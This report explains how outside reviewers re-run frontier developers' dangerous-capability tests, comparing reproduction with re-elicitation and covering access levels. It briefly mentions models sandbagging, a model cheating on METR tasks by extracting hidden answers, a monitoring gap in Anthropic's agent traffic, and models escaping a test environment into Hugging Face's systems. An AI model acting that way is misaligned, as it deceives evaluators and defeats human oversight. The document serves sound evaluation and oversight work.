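# Re-running AI developers' dangerous capability tests to check elicitation

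## Why a low test score needs checking

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before a release, mostly on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. They use the results to apply their written safety policies, which include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. When a model scores below a threshold, the developer uses the low score as part of its argument that the release is safe.

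A language model's test score depends a good deal on how the tester runs the test. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through better prompts or tools, more computing power, or further training. Under-elicitation is making so little of this effort that the score falls well below what the model could achieve with reasonable elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between the reported score and the score that better elicitation would produce. An outside reviewer re-runs a developer's tests to estimate this gap.

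### One test from start to finish

OpenAI publishes a system card, a document on safety testing, with each major model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test from the company Dyno Therapeutics on adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells. Engineers alter the virus's protein shell, or capsid, and some altered shells package DNA far worse than the natural one. A model that could predict which altered shells work would save a lot of trial and error. OpenAI uses the task as a harmless proxy for biological design skills that someone could also use to cause harm.

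The task set in the AAV test gives the model 5,000 AAV sequences with their measured packaging rates, and the model must predict the rates of 1,100 others. The tester then picks a version of the model. Safety training teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, so in areas where its models refuse, OpenAI says it reports results from a helpful-only version, which has not learned to refuse and runs with outside filters off. The model runs in a scaffold, also called a harness, which is the software that lets it use tools and work in steps. In the AAV test, the model could run Python code and search the web.

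Sampling settings control how the model produces text, such as how long it reasons before answering and how long the answer may be. The token budget caps how much text the model may read and write while attempting a task (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI's written description of the AAV test includes neither the sampling settings nor the token budget. For scale, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt when it had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attack simulated networks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

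OpenAI scores the AAV test using Spearman's rank correlation between the model's ranking of the 1,100 sequences and the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A simple baseline using an open-weight protein model scores 0.288. OpenAI provisionally set its threshold at 0.600 after taking expert advice. Astra scored 0.528, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier score of 0.529.

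This was one of four tests for OpenAI's Critical level in biology, and Astra fell short on all of them. A model at the Critical level could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging (rank correlation) | 0.600 | 0.528 | – |
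| Effect of mutations on the protein SHP2 (mean R²) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Coronavirus entry into cells (composite score) | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a bacterial virus and its host's DNA (error, lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

OpenAI concluded from these results that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical and could keep the safeguards for High, the level below. Each of the four is therefore a decisive result, meaning one that the developer's safety conclusion depends on. The AAV score is the closest to its threshold, and an elicitation gap of 0.072 would have been enough to put Astra over it.

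### What a failure shows

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists what has to be true before testers can conclude that a model cannot do something because it failed their tests. The testers must have thought of every route by which the model could cause harm. Success at the proxy task must be necessary for success at the real one, so that a model that fails the first would also fail the second. And the testers must have brought out what the model can do. Re-running a test can check only the last assumption, which is about elicitation. Even a perfect re-run of the AAV test would leave open whether virus shells are a good proxy.

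How much a low score lowers the probability that a model is dangerous depends on the quality of elicitation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a model without the ability always fails the test. If a model with the ability would pass 95% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 2%. If weak elicitation means it would pass only half the time, a failure lowers the chance to only about 18%.

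A success shows that a model can do a task, without any assumption that the testers tried hard enough. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) whose designers deliberately planted no way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, solved the range in all 12 runs. Mythos Preview failed a different AISI range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show a weakness at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. The news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* says that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in 3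 of 10 attempts. The later checkpoint may have been more able, so the first failure may have been a fair result, but the score alone was not enough to tell.

Successes need checking too, because a model can get the right answer by cheating. When the evaluation group METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated often, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR tried to estimate the length of task, measured in human working hours, that the model could complete in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure. But one success is enough to show that the ability exists, once a reviewer has confirmed from the run log (the full record of what the model wrote and did in an attempt) that the success was genuine.

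Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, so a failed test is only limited evidence that a model lacks a capability. No principled method exists for telling whether elicitation is as good as it could be, and a new scaffold or extra training may let a model succeed where it failed before. With a different scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo went from exploiting 5% of one class of software flaws to 71%. The paper also argues that a model with only some of the skills for a dangerous task might pick up the rest from material in its prompt, so failing tests of the separate skills does not rule out completing the task.

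Barnett and Thiergart do not conclude that every low score is worthless as a safety argument, though a strict reading of this point would imply it. They separate misuse by people from harm that a model does on its own. For misuse, testers need to get more out of the model than attackers will, but they don't need to find its limit. Access to a helpful-only version or a fine-tuned variant (a copy trained further to remove refusals or improve it at the tested task) can give them a real advantage. That advantage lasts only while nobody steals the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. It is probably enough against amateurs but may not be against a state. For a model acting on its own, testers would have to come close to its true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify a claim that they have. A careful review can therefore lend real support to the claim that a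 novice will not get the model to do the tested task, but much less to the claim that the model could not do it if it tried.

Barnett and Thiergart's remedy, in *Declare and Justify*, is to have developers publish the assumptions behind an evaluation and defend them before outside experts. The case for disclosure is strong. As *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, points out, a capability claim without its elicitation details is only a claim about a testing configuration. Disclosure could help attackers, but Barnett and Thiergart would let developers keep such details from the public. One can accept disclosure without accepting their much heavier proposal, that regulators could halt development where the justification is inadequate. They believe that many of these assumptions cannot be well justified today, so this rule could stop a good deal of current work.

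### How a score comes out too low

Most causes are mundane.

- The model may lack a tool that the task calls for, such as a way to run code.
- The token budget may run out too early; Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.
- The tester may allow a single attempt, which would have missed Mythos Preview's takeover of one AISI network seven times in ten, since the model managed it in 3 of 10 tries.
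- The scoring may treat refusals as wrong answers, even though the model knows the right ones.
- A broken tool, a wrongly formatted answer or a faulty grader may sink a run for a reason that is easy to fix, which makes it a spurious failure.
- The tester may use the model as it comes, when a fine-tuned variant would do better.
- The model may recognise the test and hold back on purpose.

Many testers report pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts, because a single attempt can understate what the model can do. Refusals alone can also decide a result. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical side of making biological weapons, where OpenAI uses a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63% with refusals and evasive answers marked wrong and 90% with them marked right. Astra would probably have got some of those 16 questions wrong, so 90% is an upper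 limit, and the true figure lies between the two scores and could be above or below the threshold.

Large benchmarks make such faults harder to fix, according to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). Measuring average performance takes a large sample, and testers can't manually intervene on hundreds of tasks to get a model past a refusal or a crashed server. To find the best a model can do, a tester needs to use fewer tasks and give the model more help on each.

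### Why the developer's word is not enough

The developer decides how hard to try to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities, and it gains from a low score because crossing a threshold leads to restrictions on its work. When OpenAI judged that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, it tightened access to the model, monitored all its tool use and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. This incentive can affect testing even when the developer acts in good faith. A team that sees a score just under the threshold shortly before a launch has less reason to look for a bug than a team that sees one just over it.

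Outsiders learn little about how much effort developers put into elicitation. OpenAI writes that it tried a variety of elicitation methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It also concedes that its scores are a lower bound, which fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds might exceed. Yet its conclusion depends on four scores having stayed below their thresholds. Safety policies can be just as vague about elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy half marks for elicitation because it promised prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use but offered no evidence that these would match a real attacker's efforts.

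Developers sometimes report unwelcome findings. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks, so it strengthened safeguards without waiting for proof. In November 2026 it declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) gave OpenAI credit for this declaration in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. "Cannot rule out" is a better rule than "did not reach" because it makes doubt about the elicitation a reason for more protection.

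Developers can fairly reply that they know their models best and often get more out of them than outsiders do. The cyber tests of GPT-6.2 Astra partly support this. OpenAI's own staff ran the model at a very high reasoning effort with up to 64 helper agents, and it broke into a widely used browser and a hardened operating-system kernel. Irregular, an outside security company, also tested Astra and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The targets and conditions differed, so the comparison is loose, but someone who had read only Irregular's results would have underestimated the model. Outsiders also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received Astra on October 26 and delivered its preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

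So the reply is right about skill, and an outsider's low score deserves the same suspicion as a developer's. But the reply doesn't address the developer's incentive, and being skilled doesn't show that the developer tried hard on a particular test. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes a sensible division of labour: the developer publishes its scores as lower bounds, along with the testing conditions, and independent parties get the resources to run the elicitation that the developer cannot. Something like this already happens on a small scale. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its own harness, and it suggested elicitation methods to SecureBio, which kept control of its methodology.

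Four outside reviewers matter most here. METR measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete on their own, to help assess the risks of automated AI research and loss of human control. SecureBio tests models on virology, laboratory work and evading DNA-synthesis screening. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government successor to the US AI Safety Institute, which signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Its British counterpart, AISI, was founded in 2023 and has studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

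Outside evaluators' independence has limits. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR also advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

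## Two ways to re-run a test, and how to choose

A low score can mislead because the developer made a mistake in running or reporting the test, or because it put too little effort into eliciting the capability. A reviewer can check for the first problem with a same-settings reproduction, which repeats the developer's test with the same model, code, scaffold, settings and scoring to see whether the reported score is right. Checking for the second requires an independent re-elicitation, in which the reviewer tests the same capability with their own methods to see whether the model can score higher.

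How high it should be depends on which attackers the developer is worried about. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that attackers differ widely in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and computing power.

To reproduce OpenAI's AAV result, a reviewer would give Astra the same data and tools and check whether the score was again near 0.528. To re-elicit, the reviewer might let Astra reason for longer, or give it a protein model to call, and check whether the score passed 0.600.

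*What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) defines a replication as a study for which any outcome would be evidence about an earlier claim. A reproduction easily meets this standard, since a matching number supports the developer's report and a different number undermines it. A re-elicitation meets it only if the reviewer does it well. A clearly higher score shows that the developer's test missed some of the model's capability, but a score that is no higher supports the developer's result only if the reviewer's methods would probably have raised a score that was too low.

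### What each method can find

| Fault in the developer's test | Same-settings reproduction | Independent re-elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported score | Usually reveals it | May hide it behind the effect of the new methods |
| Configuration different from the one described | Usually reveals it | May hide it in the same way |
| Bug in the test code or the scoring | Reveals it if the reviewer also checks answers by hand | Reveals it only if the reviewer replaces or inspects the faulty part |
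| Weak scaffold or missing tool | Repeats it | Can expose it |
| Small token budget or too few attempts | Repeats it | Can expose it |
| Refusals | Repeats them | Can expose them, given a helpful-only version |
| Test that is a poor proxy for the real danger | Cannot reveal it | Cannot reveal it |

A team can misreport its results without being dishonest. The essay *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of a popular coding benchmark, describes a hypothetical team that plans ten trials of a test just before a launch. Infrastructure problems invalidate three of them, everyone else is ready to release, and the team reports an average over five.

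Bugs need more care than the other errors that reproduction can catch, because re-running the same code gives the same wrong score. If a grader accepts "0.5" but rejects "1/2", for example, a re-run may match the developer's score exactly, and a careless reviewer will report a successful reproduction. To catch the bug, the reviewer has to read some of the answers as well as compare the totals.

A reproduction also repeats any weak scaffold or small budget in the original test, so even an exact match with the original result is no evidence that the elicitation was good. Weak elicitation can greatly understate a model's capability. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance about as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

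Re-elicitation can expose that kind of weakness, but a different score does not show which change caused it. Published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, have the same problem. According to *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. OpenAI used 477 of them. Two of these scores could differ because of the models, the tasks, the tools or the reasoning setting.

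### Why reproduction usually comes first

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI testers did. When researchers test an old claim with a new method and get a different result, the new method may explain the difference, and the original finding may still be sound. *Deciding What to Replicate* (Isager, van Aert et al., 2021) therefore restricts "replication" to studies that stay close to the original.

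A reviewer can get around the difficulty by reproducing the test before trying to improve on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer reports 30%. The reviewer rewrites the prompts, triples the token budget and gets 52%. All 22 points look like an elicitation gap. But if a reproduction under the developer's own settings gives 38%, the difference splits in two:

52 − 30 = (38 − 30) + (52 − 38)

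If both differences are too large to be due to chance, eight points came from an error in the original run and 14 from better elicitation. The developer then has both a bug and a weak setup to fix. The reviewer would have to change the prompts and the budget one at a time to learn how much each contributed to the 14 points.

Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a faulty grader credited wrong answers, so the developer reported 38% when the correct score was 30%. The reviewer then re-elicited with better methods, scored the answers correctly, and also got 38%. A reviewer who had skipped the reproduction would conclude that the developer's elicitation was fine, even though the better methods had added eight percentage points.

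Reproduction also helps when re-elicitation fails to raise the score. The reviewer may have reached the model's limit or may have a broken setup, and matching the developer's score first makes a broken setup less likely. The AI Security Institute's checklist for its own researchers similarly includes an appropriate baseline, a pilot study and a search for egregious failures.

A reviewer who is short of time should still skip reproduction if the developer's settings were so weak that the correct score under them would not matter. For example, if the developer tested hacking skill without giving the model a command line, it makes no difference whether the score should have been 12% or 15%. The reviewer can also skip reproduction when the only open question is whether the model can pass the threshold at all, because a genuine pass answers that regardless of what caused the improvement. The threshold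 has to fit the new settings, though, and one set for a single attempt per task does not carry over to twenty attempts. In less clear cases, reproducing a small share of the tasks gives a rough baseline for a fraction of the effort.

Sometimes the choice depends on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance that an audit can give. At the lowest level, auditors typically have a few weeks to run their own test suites, querying the model from outside. They don't reproduce a sample of the developer's internal tests until the next level, which takes months and much more access. The paper's very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level and $1 million or more for the next.

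A short review will therefore often include the reviewer's own tests but no reproduction of the developer's. A few weeks of standard tests may well elicit less from a model than the developer did, and Brundage and colleagues warn that audits at the lowest level cannot detect capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation. Auditors at the next level can also detect whether a developer has cherry-picked favourable results, which is hard to do without the developer's internal records.

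### The industry's advice

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which appeared in August of that year, sets out how leading AI companies think about outside testing. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, and the report describes its members' practices without setting a standard. It separates three purposes:

- **Confirmation** means checking how the developer did its own assessment and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. Assessors may re-run tests, review their design or examine the whole safety argument.
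- **Robustness** means testing the developer's safety claims with different methods that the assessor chooses. It includes attempts to break the model's safeguards.
- **Supplementation** means adding expertise or staff to the developer's own testing, for example by having biosecurity specialists design a test.

Same-settings reproduction is a form of confirmation, and independent re-elicitation is a form of robustness. Supplementation can improve a test, but it doesn't check the developer's claims. A reader who learns from a system card that outside experts took part in testing should find out which of these they did.

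The Frontier Model Forum writes that assessors may re-run whole test suites when the risks are high and resources allow. More commonly, they concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or near a decision threshold, such as when a model falls just short of a dangerous level of skill at autonomous AI research. Re-running such tests often reveals subtle problems, including errors in the original implementation, biased scoring and scores that shift with small changes to a prompt.

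The Forum concedes that reproduction has limits. It takes a lot of time and computing power. It may also require a nearly identical version of the model and complete documentation, down to the exact prompts and scoring rules, which is often hard to get. Perfect reproduction may be impossible where it would reveal sensitive techniques or company secrets, and models' outputs vary from run to run. Outside assessors' methods also vary in quality, and few people combine skill at elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as virology. Some of these limits apply to everyone, but the Forum's members decide for themselves how much documentation to share.

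The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a threshold, and that models near or above one might also benefit from robustness work. This makes sense if the developer has measured the distance properly. But poor elicitation can make a model seem far from the threshold, and confirming its low score would then repeat the mistake. A reviewer therefore has to check how the developer obtained the score before relying on the distance.

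### Choosing which tests to re-run

Isager and colleagues offer a simple rule for deciding which studies to replicate. Let V be the value of knowing for certain whether a claim is true, and U the current uncertainty about it, from 0 to 1. The claim is currently worth V × (1 − U). Removing all the uncertainty would make the claim worth V, so a replication could add at most V × U. A researcher then compares this gain with the cost of the replication. The rule overstates the gain because no real study removes all uncertainty, and Isager and colleagues recommend it only for ranking candidates, not for judging how much more one study is worth repeating than another.

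In a review of dangerous capability tests, the value is how much the developer's safety argument relies on the result. The uncertainty is whether a sound, well-elicited score would fall on the other side of the threshold. Both the reported score's distance from the threshold and visible weaknesses in the elicitation affect how likely that is, so the reviewer should judge them together.

In an invented example, a reviewer has ten working days and six tests, each with a threshold of 50%. Each test has a weight, and a weight of 1 means the safety conclusion would no longer hold if that test alone crossed its threshold. Before any testing, the reviewer estimates each test's chance of crossing. A test's priority is its weight times that chance, divided by the number of days the test would take.

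| Test | Score | Elicitation | Weight | Chance of crossing | Days | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 46% | Good | 1.0 | 40% | 2 | 0.200 |
| Network attack | 12% | No tools | 1.0 | 45% | 3 | 0.150 |
| AI research tasks | 38% | Small token budget | 1.0 | 35% | 4 | 0.088 |
| Evading DNA-synthesis screening | 30% | Settings not stated | 0.5 | 20% | 2 | 0.050 |
| Chemistry questions | 20% | Good | 0.3 | 5% | 1 | 0.015 |
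| Writing exploits | 5% | Fine-tuned variant, large budget | 1.0 | 2% | 6 | 0.003 |

A score just under a threshold usually deserves the first look, so the reviewer should start with the virology test. If the test has 50 problems, a score of 46% means the model solved 23, and two more would bring it to the threshold. The model could have missed two problems because the grader was too strict or a tool crashed in a few runs, and slightly better prompts could also help it solve two more. Both methods therefore have a real chance of changing the conclusion, and the reviewer should spend one day on each.

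On a network-attack test of the same size, the model would have solved only 6 tasks and would need 19 more to cross the threshold. An ordinary bug is unlikely to explain that many failures, but missing tools might. The change of scaffold that helped GPT-4 Turbo exploit software flaws added 66 points, well over the 38 needed here. If the reviewer learns that an older, weaker model with tools scored 45% on the same test, the chance of crossing might rise to 70%. That would lift the priority to about 0.233 and put the network-attack test ahead of virology. For this test, the reviewer should skip the reproduction and go straight to adding tools.

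The AI research test takes four more days. Long tasks take a lot of time to repeat, so the reviewer might reproduce a few as a baseline and spend most of the four days running tests with a larger token budget. That brings the total to nine days, and the tenth is best kept for overruns. The exploit test has the lowest score and a full weight of 1, but the developer has already used a fine-tuned variant and a large budget, so six more days would probably change nothing.

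The weak point of this method is that the chances are guesses. Halving the chance for the AI research test would lower its priority to 0.044, just below that of the DNA-screening test, so its third place is less secure than the top two places. Writing the estimates down before testing at least lets the developer and other reviewers dispute them.

A close score also carries less weight if the developer has already decided to apply the stronger safeguards whatever the result, because re-running the test will then have little effect on the release decision. OpenAI made that choice when it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra's cyber skills.

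Ranking by priority suits a reviewer who wants to check one safety conclusion. FORRT's *Choosing the Target Study*, a guide for replication researchers, stresses that the right way to choose depends on the goal. Large replication projects in psychology and cancer biology have aimed instead to judge how reliable a whole field is. A reviewer who wants to know how often a developer's scores are wrong should pick tests at random, because tests chosen for looking suspicious will make the developer's work seem worse than it is. Random selection also helps when reviews are repeated, because a developer that can predict which tests will be re-run can take care with only those. A longer review should therefore include at least one test chosen at random.

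## What the reviewer needs from the developer

After choosing which tests to re-run, the reviewer has to ask the developer for the materials. An independent re-elicitation can start with little more than the model, the tasks and the scoring rules, but a same-settings reproduction needs nearly everything in this table.

| Material | What the reviewer uses it for | What they can still check without it |
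|---|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint (saved version) of the model | Testing the model that produced the score | The developer's records of the test; a new score may differ because the model does |
| Task files and their version | Setting the same questions | The same skill on similar public tasks |
| Evaluation code | Repeating the run and looking for bugs | The score under newly written code, though any difference could come from either program |
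| Scaffold | Giving the model the same tools and way of working | Whether another scaffold gets a higher score |
| System prompts (standing instructions to the model) | Seeing whether an instruction held the model back | How the model does under the reviewer's own instructions |
| Sampling settings | Matching how the model reasoned and answered | How far the score moves across plausible settings |
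| Token budget | Telling a model that failed from one that ran out of room | The score at several budgets |
| Number of attempts | Calculating the same statistic, such as an average or pass@k | The reviewer's own average and pass@k |
| Scoring rules and grader model | Marking answers the same way | A sample of answers, marked by hand |
| Per-task results | Recalculating the total and finding the tasks that changed | Whether the totals agree |
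| Run logs | Finding out why the model failed | Failures in the reviewer's own runs |
| Helpful-only and fine-tuned versions | Separating refusal from inability | Tasks that the released model doesn't refuse |
| Records of elicitation methods tried and dropped | Judging how hard the developer tried | Whether the reviewer's methods do better |

Small differences in these materials can change a score substantially. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, report that OpenAI ran it in a format where the model picks a single correct answer. OpenAI's o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both in its own recommended format, where the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had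 also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. A reviewer who knew only the name of the test could have used SecureBio's format, got 44% for o3 and wrongly reported that OpenAI's score was 15 points too high.

The score can also change if the reviewer uses a different grader, even when the answers are the same. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that AI graders recognise answers from their own model family and mark them more generously.

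If a developer will share only a few things, the reviewer should press for the per-task results and run logs, which are useful even without access to the model. With them, the reviewer can recompute the score, look for blank or cut-off answers and mark a sample by hand. Sometimes the developer won't have them. For example, SecureBio gives developers only summary statistics from its tests, so that they can't tune a model to particular tasks. A reviewer would have to ask SecureBio for the detailed results and logs.

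The reviewer also needs the developer's records of methods it tried and dropped, which are easy to overlook. Suppose a team tries six prompts on twenty practice tasks, then runs the full test with the third-best prompt because it costs the least to run. The reported score is accurate and a reproduction will match it, but the reviewer could see at once from the team's notes that a better prompt existed. A developer that kept no such notes can't show much of its elicitation effort, so its low score deserves less weight.

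### Confirming that it is the same model

A reviewer usually accesses the model over the internet and sees only a model name and the text it returns. Developers save many checkpoints during training, so the name may not identify which checkpoint the reviewer is testing.

The developer can help by recording a hash of the model's weights with every test result. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anything in the file does. A reviewer on the developer's premises could compute the hash of the model now running and compare it with the recorded one to check that the model is the same. An outside reviewer never sees the file, so they have to compare the model's behaviour instead.

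The most sensitive comparison uses log-probabilities, which show the probability the model gave each token. The reviewer feeds the model a passage from the original run logs and compares the log-probabilities with those the developer saved. The same weights should give nearly the same values, with small differences due to hardware. Without log-probabilities, the reviewer can ask a fixed set of questions many times and compare the answers with the original ones, task by task. This will expose a very different model but may miss a slightly later checkpoint. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can change a good deal in the weeks before release, so the reviewer should ask the same questions again at the end.

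These checks are good at catching honest mix-ups but weak against deceit, since the developer supplies both the model and the records. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed, so the reviewer also needs the launch records of the original run to connect that file to the reported score.

Outsiders have to take some other claims largely on trust. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has a stronger model it didn't mention.

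### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels (AL1 to AL3) for outside evaluators. Each level includes everything in the one before. The levels mean the following for someone re-running a test.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the tests | Working days | Checks it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, with raw reasoning; earlier checkpoints; helpful-only versions; filters off | System prompt, the model's tools and permissions, and the developer's assertions about its internal tests | At least 20 | Re-elicitation with the reviewer's own prompts and scaffold |
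| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control of sampling, log-probabilities | Sampling settings, tool configurations and detailed descriptions of test methods | At least 20 | Approximate reproduction; tests of fine-tuned variants; comparison of log-probabilities |
| AL3 | The model's internal activity, and fine-tuning with custom training goals | Scaffold design, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 | Close reproduction; reading the original run logs; looking inside the model for signs that it held back |

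None of the levels explicitly includes the task files or the evaluation code, so a reviewer who wants to reproduce a score has to ask for them separately. The most useful documents, the scaffold and the transcripts, come with AL3, which also includes the most sensitive kind of model access. That access covers the model's internal activity, which the reviewer doesn't need to reproduce a score. Charnock and colleagues let developers mix levels, so a reviewer checking a low score should ask for AL2 access to the model with AL3 information.

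Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. They took the 20 days from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to build their own scaffolds or re-run failed tests. Log-probabilities can save some time because they give a more precise estimate from fewer samples.

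### What the STREAM standard asks for

A reviewer without special access has to work from what the developer publishes. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, each with a minimum for half credit and a longer list for full credit. The ones that matter most for re-running a test ask the developer to state:

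- which versions of the model it tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and which safeguards were on
- how many questions it used, the answer format, and any departure from the test designer's method
- who or what graded the answers, with an example of the prompt for an AI grader
- how it prompted the model and what tools and scaffold it provided, plus, for full credit, the temperature, the limits on tokens or time, and any fine-tuning data
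- how many runs it did, how uncertain the score is, and what happened under other test conditions

Even a report that met every STREAM criterion would not let an outsider repeat most tests. STREAM requires one example question per test and a description of the scaffold, but no code, per-task results or run logs. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that private models, scaffolds and tests can rule out replication however detailed the report is. An outsider could come close if the model and the test were both public and the scaffold open-source. Otherwise, a STREAM report mainly helps a reviewer spot weak settings before asking for access. STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for an honest description of a poor test.

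Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. The reports fell well short of it. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind's never met more than 5 of 19. No report gave full details of elicitation, and OpenAI's description of the AAV test still lacked them more than a year later.

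A reviewer can fill some gaps by asking for documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its risk report. Documents like these can expose a weak argument, but they can't show whether a test would produce the same score if it were run again.

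### Working inside the company

Some materials are hard to send to a reviewer. A developer's evaluation code may depend on internal services that don't exist outside the company, and a reviewer who rebuilds those services may introduce new errors. An alternative is an embedded assessment, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically in the company's offices.

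In the first pilot, in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. Changing a single setting could let an agent's traffic escape monitoring, a flaw that METR thought would be very hard to find without inside knowledge. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They reviewed about 1,300 run logs with AI help that cost roughly $400,000. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the logs, and they could not query the model involved.

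Longer arrangements began in the autumn. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. One of them is Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. It is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas of work, all about whether models try to subvert human control. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

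Embedded access would be well suited to checking a low score on a dangerous capability test, although neither of the first two pilots set out to do this and Apollo's doesn't either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists capability testing among its possible uses, because developers may grant deeper access to people on site. It also suggests giving evaluators pre-release models, evaluation transcripts and elicitation logs. An embedded reviewer could look up the launch record of the original test, confirm the model's hash, rerun the same job on the developer's systems and compare the results task by task.

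Working on site helps less with re-elicitation, since a reviewer can do most of it remotely with their own tools. It also doesn't guarantee access to the model, as the OpenAI investigation shows. Before starting, the reviewer should get the developer to agree in writing to provide the checkpoint and enough computing power, and to let the reviewer launch runs.

### Developers' objections

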